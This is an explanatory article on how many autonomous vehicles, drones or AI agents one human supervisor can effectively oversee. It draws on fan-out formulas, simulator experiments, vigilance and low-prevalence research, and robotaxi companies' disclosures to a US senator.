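# How Many Autonomous Systems Can One Person Supervise? Staffing Ratios and Commercial Pressure

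## What does a staffing ratio for human supervision measure?

Human supervision of autonomous systems means keeping people on duty to watch, help or take over from machines that otherwise act by themselves, or to approve or check what those machines do. Engineers call this supervisory control. Robotaxi companies do it, as do drone operators, platforms whose software removes posts, and firms that use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code or buying things online). A staffing ratio is the number of machines, or machine actions, per supervisor. At a ratio of 1 to 50, one person supervises fifty machines.

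In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven American developers of self-driving vehicles for their staffing ratios, among other information. These ratios are hard to interpret because a person supervising fifty machines can have a quiet shift or an impossible one, depending on what they have to do for each machine. A company can also truthfully report two ratios for the same operation that differ fivefold.

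### Five jobs that people call human oversight

The usual phrase for all of this, "human in the loop", is imprecise. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven things that person may be doing, from setting a goal to investigating an incident. Five jobs matter for staffing.

Most people probably picture supervision as continuous watching, where someone looks at the machines, or at screens showing their status, for the whole shift and has to spot trouble unprompted. An operator watching a dashboard of warehouse robots does this job.

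Answering requests is different, because the person looks only when the machine sends a request. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, described remote specialists who advise a driverless truck when it requests help. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, stressed in its own letter to the senator that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. An agent answers one car's request, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for another. The weakness is that a machine sends no request if it makes a mistake without detecting a problem.

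When a person must approve each action beforehand, the machine waits until they agree. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate and contrast it with a switch, where the machine goes ahead unless someone vetoes the action. If the supervisor falls asleep, the machine stays stopped at a gate but keeps going under a switch. With AI agents, the approver is often just the user who assigned the task, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says blurs the distinction between user and overseer. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the request as notification, not approval.

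Reviewing samples means checking a fraction of what the machines did, hours or weeks later. It comes too late to fix the case under review, but it can change how the system behaves next time and reveal patterns that no single case shows. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of fairness between groups, which a reviewer can only judge across many decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this kind of review scales well but catches individual harm late.

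Taking direct control means that the person steers, brakes or flies. While that lasts, one person has one machine.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

The vehicle industry distinguishes between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant worker answers a vehicle's question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the distant worker steers, brakes or accelerates. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also counts someone as a remote driver if they only watch the road, ready to intervene immediately when safety depends on it, even if they never touch a control. Its definition of remote assistance excludes any such intervention.

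That seems the right test for staffing too. A remote assistant can serve many cars because each car is supposed to stay safe while it waits for help, but a remote driver has to watch one car the whole time.

Companies differ in how much control they give remote workers. Aurora's specialists cannot drive a truck. Tesla's remote workers can drive a car as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, they may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, and the company said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. Markey's office had argued in its original letters that it can be hard to tell operating a vehicle from giving it specific directives. That argument has some merit. His office's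 later report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, who was not driving the car.

### Counting the people and counting the machines

Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines around the clock and employs 100 people to supervise them, with 20 on duty at any moment. The ratio of supervisors to machines is 1 to 50 counting only the people on duty, or 1 to 10 counting everyone employed. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants to look well staffed will prefer the second. The first is the relevant one for safety, because only the people on duty are supervising the machines.

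The two differ because a week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40 of them. A post that must always be filled therefore takes 4.2 people before allowing for illness, holidays and training, so four to five is normal. The companies' shift patterns give about the same answer. Interiano described 12-hour shifts at Aurora that alternate between three and four days a week, which averages 42 hours and gives exactly four people per post. Tesla's remote workers spend about 7.5 hours of a shift in the seat. If they work five shifts a week, a post takes about 4.5 of them.

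The number of machines is just as ambiguous. If 400 of the 1,000 machines are charging or under repair, the 20 people on duty have 30 working machines each, not 50. Waymo (2026) stated that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent on duty, but the number of cars on the road at any given moment must be lower than 3,000. The 70 also includes the senior team that deals with collisions and the police, so fewer than 70 people are free to answer an ordinary question.

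### Why 1 to 50 can be ample or hopeless

Suppose the 20 people and the 1,000 machines stay the same and only the job changes. In this invented example, each machine takes ten actions an hour that could do some harm, and every two hours it sends a request for help that takes a person one minute to answer.

| Job | What each person on duty faces | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | 50 machines at once | 72 seconds of attention per machine per hour |
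| Answering requests | 25 requests an hour | Busy for 25 minutes of each hour |
| Approving each action beforehand | 500 actions an hour | 7.2 seconds per action, with no pauses |
| Reviewing a 1% sample afterwards | 5 actions an hour | 12 minutes per action |
| Taking direct control | 1 machine | All of it, while 49 others go without |

A ratio of one supervisor to 50 machines is generous if the supervisor only reviews samples of their work. It is also comfortable on average for answering requests, as long as they do not all arrive together. The ratio is unworkable if the supervisor must approve every action, unless the actions are trivial. If supervisors must drive the machines, 20 people can drive only 20 of 1,000 at a time, which leaves 980 without a driver.

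Experiments show the same spread. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes tests of experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. Five operators monitored the health of several aircraft, checking systems such as engines and communications. With a paper checklist, monitoring five aircraft exhausted them in under an hour. With a display that gave each aircraft a single status icon, they could handle about 15. When the display also included graphs for tracing a fault to its source, they spent more attention on diagnosis, and the number fell to about 10. Ten operators then had to run missions with three aircraft, such as guarding a building, following a suspicious vehicle or scanning a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the end. The samples are tiny and the software is a decade old, so I would not put much weight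 on the exact figures of 15 and 3. The fivefold gap between monitoring and controlling is the more useful finding, and it is why formal estimates of how many systems one person can handle, known as fan-out, have to start from a particular task.

### Other ways to measure the load

If the ratio depends this much on the job, it makes sense to measure the work directly. Four measures come up repeatedly.

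Actions per reviewer-hour is the natural unit where people approve or review actions one at a time. Seconds per decision is roughly the inverse. A reviewer with 500 actions an hour has at most 7.2 seconds for each, and less after breaks, loading times and the occasional hard case. The share of actions seen also matters, because reviewers can easily be given more time per action by having them look at fewer. In the table, the people reviewing samples have twelve minutes for each action they review, but they never see 99% of all actions.

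Time to answer is the delay between a machine's request and a person's reply. Waymo put its average at "a matter of seconds". Time to answer differs from network latency, which is the time a signal spends in transit. Waymo gave its median one-way latency as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Hiring more people shortens the wait for a free agent but does not reduce latency.

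Waymo reported that its cars resolve the vast majority of their own requests before an agent replies, so a count of requests does not show how many decisions people make. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their remote workers step in, so outsiders cannot currently calculate workload from the ratio of vehicles to people.

### What makes supervision meaningful

A light workload still does not guarantee that supervision does any good. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself improve outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which treats "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, names four conditions for effective oversight: the person can make a difference to the system or its effects, knows enough about the situation, controls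 their own attention and actions, and wants to reduce the risk. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Together, these criteria mean in practice that the person has to notice the problem, understand it, have the time and power to act, and change the outcome often enough to matter.

Whether supervisors notice a problem depends partly on what the screen displays and partly on how bored they are. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that almost anyone's mind would wander. That person's oversight is ineffective however good the controls are.

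Noticing a fault and understanding it are separate steps. In the drone study, operators with the improved displays spotted most faults within about five seconds, but before they had the graphs, they took an average of 13 minutes to find the cause.

A person who has only a split second to override a system does not really have that option, even if the other conditions are met.

A reviewer's power to intervene can fail in ways that are easy to miss from outside. The stop button may not work, or the workplace may ignore the reviewer's objections by default. It can also fail because of incentives, since someone who must file a report every time they overrule the machine may stop overruling it.

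Adding machines affects some of these conditions more than others. A stop button works as well for the fiftieth machine as for the first, but the person has to divide their attention, understanding and time among all the machines. Assigning them too many should therefore reduce those three first.

"Often enough to matter" is vague, and nobody has really made it precise. Baum and Laux concede that it is hard to set a threshold when there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Lawmakers who require human oversight have the same problem. But one can at least measure how often the person gets it right.

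### Catch rate, false alarm rate and the trouble with approval rates

Two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy. The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty actions the reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer stops.

Say an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless. A reviewer stops 15 of the harmful ones and 49 of the harmless ones. The catch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%.

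One needs both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, because either is trivial to perfect alone. A reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%, and one who approves everything has a false alarm rate of zero. Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the supervision of AI. The theory separates two things: how well the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and how suspicious the reviewer has to be before refusing. A manager who complains about delays can raise the level of suspicion the reviewer needs without changing the reviewer's ability to tell the actions apart, which lowers both the false alarm rate and the catch rate.

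This fairly good reviewer stopped 64 actions, of which 49 were harmless. About three-quarters of its refusals were mistakes because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

The reviewer in the example approved 936 of 1,000 actions, or 93.6%. A rate that high does not by itself indicate rubber-stamping, since a perfect reviewer would have approved 98%, or 99.8% if only two of the actions had been harmful. But a colleague who read nothing and refused 64 actions at random would have the same approval rate as the reviewer, with an expected catch rate of 6.4% instead of 75%, so the approval rate cannot distinguish the two. Baum and Laux make a related point about people who watch a system and deliberately leave it alone. Such a person is not idle, because they would have stepped in had something gone wrong, whereas someone who clicks "approve" without judgment is not overseeing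 anything.

An approval rate becomes informative once someone knows roughly how many of the actions were harmful. If 20 of the 1,000 were harmful and the reviewer approved 999, the reviewer caught at most one of the 20, or 5%. Estimating the number of harmful actions requires a second, independent review of what the first reviewer approved, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the approvals as well as the refusals.

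## How many machines can one person manage at once?

Catch rates measure how well a supervisor judges the actions they look at. A supervisor with too many machines looks too late or not at all. Since the early 2000s, researchers working on robots and military drones have tried to predict fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle before this happens.

The standard formula uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back up. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, credit the formula to the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich:

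fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a warehouse robot runs well for nine minutes and then needs one minute of an operator's attention. While it runs, the operator can attend to nine other robots for one minute each and return to the first just as it needs help again. Dividing the running time by the attention time and adding one for the first robot gives a total of ten robots.

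Whether the "plus one" belongs depends on what the machine does while a person attends to it. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divide activity time, which is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command, by interaction time. If the robot keeps working during the interaction, as a car keeps moving while someone steers it, the answer is again ten. If it stands still, as a factory robot does during set-up, the answer is nine, because one of the ten robots is always idle.

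Ten is a best case because the formula holds only under the conditions listed in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007). Machines must need help one at a time, so that no queue forms. The operator must never sit idle while a machine needs help, and must always turn to the right machine. The machines must also be identical and independent of each other, and switching between them must take no time.

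Even if all of that were true, the operator in the example would be busy for sixty minutes of every hour. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Capping utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy, at 70% reduces the number of robots from ten to seven, even if nothing goes wrong.

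### Adding the time that machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell's main contribution was to put waiting into the formula. A machine in trouble can wait for three reasons. The operator may be busy with another machine, or may not have noticed the problem. Or the operator may have started on the problem but still be working out what is going on, which includes reorientation, the time it takes to recall what this particular machine was doing. They print the corrected formula like this:

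FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. WT is the total time spent in queues plus the time lost because the operator had not noticed a problem. They attribute the second kind of waiting to a loss of situation awareness, the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. WTI is the time a machine waits while the operator deals with it. It is part of the interaction time, so the brackets around it do not mean multiplication.

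Suppose, in the same example, that reorientation adds half a minute to each interaction, each robot waits half a minute in a queue, and the operator takes another minute to notice the problem. The denominator grows from one minute to three, so the operator can manage four robots (9/3 + 1) instead of ten. One minute of waiting alone would cut the number to 5.5.

The correction is a penalty for waiting. A robot in a queue uses none of the operator's time, so an operator who accepted the delays could still visit ten robots, though each would spend longer in a bad state. Cummings and Mitchell argue that waits in effect lengthen the interaction, and they offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

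Twelve people took part in the test, nine of them serving officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, using one of four versions of the planning software, with three people assigned to each version. The drones flew themselves, while the person changed the drones' plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with thirteen.

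In the busier session, adding the measured waits to the formula cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Problems that nobody had noticed caused 72% of all waiting in that session. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. For instance, people forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger zone.

The 36% fall occurred under management by exception, in which the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. The software armed and fired the weapons by itself, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action. This removed much of the routine work, but operators still had to notice when a route needed changing, and sometimes they did not.

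Operators did worse with another, seemingly more helpful version of the software, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. They became so absorbed in adjusting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and by the end they were not effectively controlling even the four they had.

With three people per version, none of these percentages is precise. The researchers also counted any time when a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing as unawareness, so someone silently working out what to do could have counted as unaware.

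### What limited people in the simulators

Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula by holding races with cash prizes. In each race, eight people each had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in a maze that stayed dark until a robot explored it. The controls were the same throughout, but some robots were cleverer than others. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once.

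| Type of robot | Fan-out with obstacles over 35% of the maze | Fan-out with obstacles over 22% of the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out varied about sixfold depending on the robot and the maze. Fan-out for the cleverest robots fell by 44% when the maze got more cluttered, which suggests that a staffing ratio that works on open roads may fail in a busy city centre. When people had to scroll to see the whole maze, fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97. With the simplest robot at its fastest speed, fan-out was 0.89, meaning that people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

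Motivation also mattered. In earlier trials without prizes, some of the paid students did not try very hard, although videotapes showed that they could have managed more robots. Results from a contest with prizes may therefore not apply to someone working late in a long shift.

Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, because most of it happens in the operator's head. They split it into choosing which robot to help, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling should take longer with more robots, and there was some sign of this. When they slowed the bouncing robots so that each needed attention less often, fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4 and the calculated effort per interaction rose by about 40%. If choosing and recalling do take longer, each extra machine makes all the others slightly harder to manage, and the formula overstates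 what a person can do with a large fleet.

Crandall and Cummings measured how much the robots got done, because a person can keep many robots moving without accomplishing much. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze in eight-minute sessions. At the end of each session, the maze "blew up" and destroyed any robot still inside. To pick up an object, the person had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for checking a camera image.

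The number of objects rose until people had six robots and then levelled off. People with six or eight robots also lost more of them in the explosion than people with two or four. Overall, people performed best with between four and six robots. Interactions did not get longer as the team grew, contrary to what Olsen and Wood's data suggest. Instead, people got worse at choosing which robot to help next, even though the screen displayed a warning beside each robot that needed something.

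Crandall and Cummings then checked whether the formulas would have predicted this result. None of the four methods they tried consistently predicted the four to six robots that people could actually manage. People with only two robots kept changing their routes, which made neglect time look short, while people with eight robots left them alone for longer. As a result, the fan-out predicted by the basic formula rose almost in a straight line with the number of robots in the trial, and it was in the right range only when the trial already had six or eight. The version with waiting times gave steadier predictions, but they were too low.

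A company therefore has to test people with roughly the number of machines it intends to give them, because it cannot calculate how to staff a large fleet from the two times it measures in a small pilot.

### Where "four to five" and "twelve" come from

Researchers often write that one person can control four to five vehicles, or supervise up to twelve. Both figures come from a review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. For each of several simulator experiments, they compared the largest number of vehicles that people had handled effectively with how much of the work the software did. They divided the work into keeping the vehicle stable, navigating, and managing the mission, for example by choosing targets. In every experiment the software kept the vehicle stable.

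People could handle one or two drones when they also had to navigate or manage the mission without help. When some of the navigation was automated and software proposed actions for a person to approve, the maximums in three sets of experiments were four, four and five, which is where the figure "four to five" comes from.

The figure of twelve comes from an experiment in which operators set only high-level goals for Tomahawk cruise missiles, which did all their own flying and navigating. According to the review, a fast missile on a one-way trip leaves little time for a person to do anything else. A similar experiment gave a maximum of eight for small munitions that searched for targets and divided the work among themselves, but the experiment assumed abilities that no real weapon had yet.

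The review attributes the jump from five to between eight and twelve to management by exception, and later authors, including Porat and colleagues in their drone study, have repeated this explanation. But the review's table says the Tomahawk operators approved actions in advance and had no part in navigation. Removing navigation from the job explains the jump at least as well. This matters for staffing because giving someone a veto over fifty decisions is quite different from removing those decisions from their job.

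A higher maximum can also come with worse supervision. In one of the experiments behind the "four", researchers tested four, six and eight combat drones and found that operators had got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually right. With more automation, operators let the drones destroy more things that were not targets. In another experiment, with up to four drones, people did better when they had to approve an action than when they could only veto it. The review also describes the American Patriot missile system, which gave its crews about 15 seconds to veto a computer's decision to fire during the war in Iraq. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

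Cummings, Bruni and colleagues did not intend these figures as limits. They assigned the levels of automation after the fact to experiments that others had designed for other purposes, and in most of those experiments "effective" meant that expert observers found the performance acceptable. They also describe a separate model that counted fuel, delays and missed targets. In that model, the best number for one strike mission was two to four drones, and performance got significantly worse beyond about five. A person can therefore cope with more drones than is best for the mission.

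### A second kind of task can cost more than extra machines

Experiments on ground vehicles show how much switching between tasks matters. Porat and colleagues asked experienced soldiers to send a slow unmanned vehicle along a simulated border fence. At first they worked in pairs, with one person steering and the other watching for hazards. Then one person did both jobs for one vehicle. Finally, one person only watched for hazards, but for five vehicles.

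| Arrangement | Obstacles missed | Time to identify a hazard on the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, one vehicle | 3% | 3 seconds |
| One person steering and looking, one vehicle | 6% | 9 seconds |
| One person only looking, five vehicles | 4% | 4.5 seconds |

Supervising one vehicle in two ways was harder than supervising five in one way. Only three people tried the second and third arrangements, so the percentages are rough, but the difference in the time taken is large. By the same logic, someone supervising ten vehicles who also answers customers' calls and writes incident reports may have less attention to spare than someone supervising twenty who does neither.

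Nehme and Cummings note that an operator supervising a mixed fleet needs time to call up a different mental picture whenever they switch to another kind of vehicle or task. But in their computer simulation, a mixed fleet could improve performance if it left the operator less busy overall and the operator chose sensibly which vehicle to deal with next.

People also cope with overload by dropping part of the task. When Porat and colleagues gave single operators four drones and four video feeds, the operators felt lost, and some stopped looking at one drone. That drone was unsupervised, even though the nominal ratio was still one operator to four drones.

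### Do people do better with time to spare?

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search simulated buildings for explosives, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs that shared a set of robots. Each person in a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots than a person working alone.

People working in pairs had more attention to spare. In the harder version of the task, with 14 robots, a simulated commander kept sending questions. People in pairs answered 42% more of these than people working alone, and they reported less mental effort and time pressure.

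But the pairs' spare attention helped them find few additional mines. Two people together found about 30 hidden mines on average, and one person alone found 28. Whetten and colleagues attributed the small difference to the task, since most of the mines lay near doorways and the rest were scattered and hard to find. That is plausible, but it means the experiment shows only that pairs had spare capacity, not whether spare capacity improves supervision.

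To explore that, they built a computer model of an operator whose robots each need attention for a tenth of the time, like the warehouse robots in the earlier example. The formula gives a fan-out of ten, but in the model total performance peaked at five robots, which left half the operator's capacity free. The operator could use that free time to help robots before their performance dropped to the minimum. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for the effort of communicating.

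This is the most direct argument for staffing well below the limit, but it rests on a simple model. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal amount of slack depends on their assumptions. The model leaves out mistakes and the loss from switching attention between robots. It also assumes that extra attention makes a robot perform better, although a bored operator might meddle. Wages are left out too. The arrangement with two operators costs twice as much in labour, and a company would have to decide whether the improvement is worth it.

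Porat and colleagues provide some mixed evidence from human operators. With two drones watching a building, a pair of operators did about as well as one person and found the job boring. With three drones, a team of three missed 1% of the vehicles entering and leaving, while a single operator with extra software tools missed 3%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, against 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of three and a half. With four drones, the team spent much of its time talking. Extra people helped once the load was high enough, but coordinating took up some of the capacity they added.

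### Remote operators of road vehicles

Most of these experiments involve search robots or drones. Road vehicles have to deal with traffic, which makes waiting more dangerous. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, imagine three cars that can drive themselves on ordinary roads but need a remote driver at every roundabout. One person can drive only one car at a time, so two cars must never reach roundabouts at the same time. Traffic would soon disrupt any planned spacing between them. If the cars have to keep moving, the only safe plan is to send them through the city one at a time. If they can pull over and wait, as remote assistance assumes, the problem largely disappears, although a stopped car can still block a road or an ambulance.

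Nickerson and Skiena also cite a study in which the average remote-driving intervention lasted 161 seconds, and they doubt that anyone could monitor other vehicles during one. At that length, each car would have to run for about 24 minutes without help to give a fan-out of ten, even if no two cars ever needed help at the same time.

Two decades later, researchers are still trying to determine how many robots one person can manage. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed 35 nonmilitary studies in which one person managed several robots. The teams ranged from one robot to twenty, and about half the studies examined how the number of robots affected performance. The few that looked for the point at which adding another robot stops helping put it at six or nine. Most of the studies involved search and rescue, and most of those that measured workload relied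 on a questionnaire. Some researchers reported that more automation reduced workload, while others reported that it did not necessarily improve results.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested how well remote operators using different kinds of controls handled simultaneous requests from several automated cars at road works. It leaves open the maximum number of vehicles one person can manage, and quotes earlier researchers who asked how many extra people are needed when someone looking after several vehicles has to take over one of them. It could be as many as one for each remaining vehicle. Fan-out doesn't account for this because it describes a person working alone, whereas in a control centre colleagues can look after the other vehicles.

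*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) cites recent work that estimates remote assistants' mental workload from eye movements, skin conductance and heart activity. These measurements could eventually reveal overload before anyone makes a mistake, which neither the formula nor an end-of-session questionnaire can do.

### What the numbers can say about a real fleet

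The fan-out formula is still useful for checking whether a company's ratio is possible. Waymo's figures work out at roughly 43 vehicles per remote agent on duty, far above anything in these experiments. A ratio that high is not necessarily unsafe, but it requires that the average vehicle take up no more than 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour, or 59 seconds to keep agents below 70% utilisation. This is plausible for cars that mostly drive themselves and need only short answers from agents, but confirming it would require the intervention rates that the companies refused to give Markey's office.

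The experiments also suggest that the ratio should fall when the surroundings get more complicated, when staff take on a second kind of task, or when a machine cannot wait safely. It can rise when the machines need help less often. A company that doubles the number of machines per person should be able to point to a change of this kind.

None of these experiments can establish the right ratio for a particular fleet. The participants were often students, and most sessions lasted between eight minutes and about an hour, too short to show how attention fades over a real shift. The machines were usually identical and their problems unrelated, whereas real cars share software, weather and a mobile network, so they can all need help at once.

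The experimenters also knew when each machine was in trouble, because they had written the simulation. A company that calculates neglect time from its log of help requests will count a car that fails to detect its own mistake as one that needs no attention. The more often this happens, the more the formula will overestimate how many machines one person can manage.

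## How well do people catch rare faults when almost everything goes right?

When a machine fails to detect its own mistake, a person has to spot it without an alert, and may miss it even with time to spare. People watching for rare events detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like (the low-prevalence effect). People also check a machine less once it has usually been right, which is called automation complacency.

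The vigilance decrement matters most for someone watching a dashboard, because the signals in vigilance experiments come and go. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screener's image stays up until the screener moves on. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions or reviews samples works like a screener, so the low-prevalence effect is more relevant to them than the vigilance decrement.

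### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrew watched radar screens over the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed. For two hours, an observer watched a line like a clock hand move in regular steps round a plain white background, and had to notice the occasional double jump. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council.

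Many later experiments found the same early drop. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals per hour. One group's detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%, and the other two groups' rates fell from around 70% to just over 50%. In the late 1970s, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had 52 people watch a simulation of a highly automated air traffic display for two hours. They took significantly longer to notice changes as the session went on.

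Thirty signals an hour is one every two minutes, and a robotaxi should do something dangerous far less often than that. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a smaller share of signals when they are rarer. People also do worse when harmless background events come faster, even if the proportion of events that matter stays the same. Adding machines to a screen could therefore hurt detection even if the new machines are as reliable as the old ones.

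Experiments conflict on whether people's performance declines over time when they watch several sources at once. In one experiment with three displays, performance began to fall from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. If control room operators show no decline over a shift, they may have been missing many faults from the start.

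### Unable to see the fault, or reluctant to report it

The catch rate can fall because a watcher gets worse at telling faults from normal behaviour or becomes more reluctant to raise the alarm. False alarms also fall in the second case, but not in the first.

Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell faults from normal behaviour with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

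Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 75% of harmful actions and stopped 5% of harmless ones, has a d′ of 2.3. If that reviewer became more reluctant to stop actions, so that false alarms fell to 1%, the catch rate would drop to about 50% but d′ would stay the same.

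Missing a fault and hesitating to act on it need different remedies. A clearer display may help someone who cannot see the fault, but it will do little for someone who has learned that stopping the line causes trouble. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions among the things that shape a monitor's judgment.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement comes from a growing reluctance to report faults or a declining ability to detect them. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only growing reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a real loss of ability. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions seemed to settle the matter when it found that ability declined in the vast majority of them.

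Thomson and colleagues later objected that this could be an artefact. People in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall. If they become more reluctant to report a target, only the catch rate drops, and the formula shows a loss of ability that never happened. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in words for other creatures, which were easier to confuse with the targets and drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to the targets and these lures, the apparent loss of ability disappeared, but the reluctance remained.

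More recent analyses add lapses, moments when the person does not respond at all, perhaps because they have looked away or are thinking about something else. One study found reluctance, lapses and some loss of ability, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that follow-up studies using the same method confirmed only the first two. *The vigilance decrement* still describes ruling out a loss of ability for every kind of task as unwarranted. But if reluctance and lapses cause most missed faults, a supervisor could pass a test on detecting a fault and still miss that fault later the same day.

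One explanation for the reluctance is that people start a watch expecting too many signals, then report less often as they learn how rare signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. If it is right, the catch rate falls because watchers' expectations become more accurate.

### Overload or boredom?

Researchers also disagree about why attention fades. According to overload theories, watching is hard work that gradually uses up mental capacity. Underload theories attribute the decline to monotony, which lowers alertness so that people start thinking about other things. A third view is that people keep reassessing whether the task deserves their attention more than other things they could think about.

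An overloaded supervisor needs fewer machines, but a bored one might do better with more to do.

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tried to tell the three theories apart. Across two experiments, 123 people responded to targets while also doing a tracking task in a driving simulator. Performance should decline most with fast targets if overload is the cause, and with slow targets if underload is. The declines differed between measures and between fast and slow targets, and Rann and Almor concluded that all three theories were partly right. The sessions lasted only about 12 minutes, though, which is hardly long enough to produce the boredom of a night shift.

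### Missing what is rarely there

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, but let half of their twenty participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. The participants, all young adults, each searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit.

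| Displays containing a tool | Misses, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Misses, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

The figures for people who could not correct themselves give a d′ of about 3.7 in every row, which looks like pure reluctance to report a tool. This estimate is fragile, since the top and bottom rows rest on six or seven false alarms each. Fleck and Mitroff argued instead that people had got so used to pressing "absent" that they pressed it before they could stop themselves, and often realised straight away that they had missed a tool. Signal detection theory describes the pattern of errors, and pressing too hastily can produce the same pattern as reluctance.

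This result is encouraging because an undo option is easy to add. But with only ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect of rarity that remained after people corrected their answers. Haste also doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. It describes three other possible causes: people stop searching sooner, they require stronger evidence before calling something a target, or their eyes are less drawn to things that look like one.

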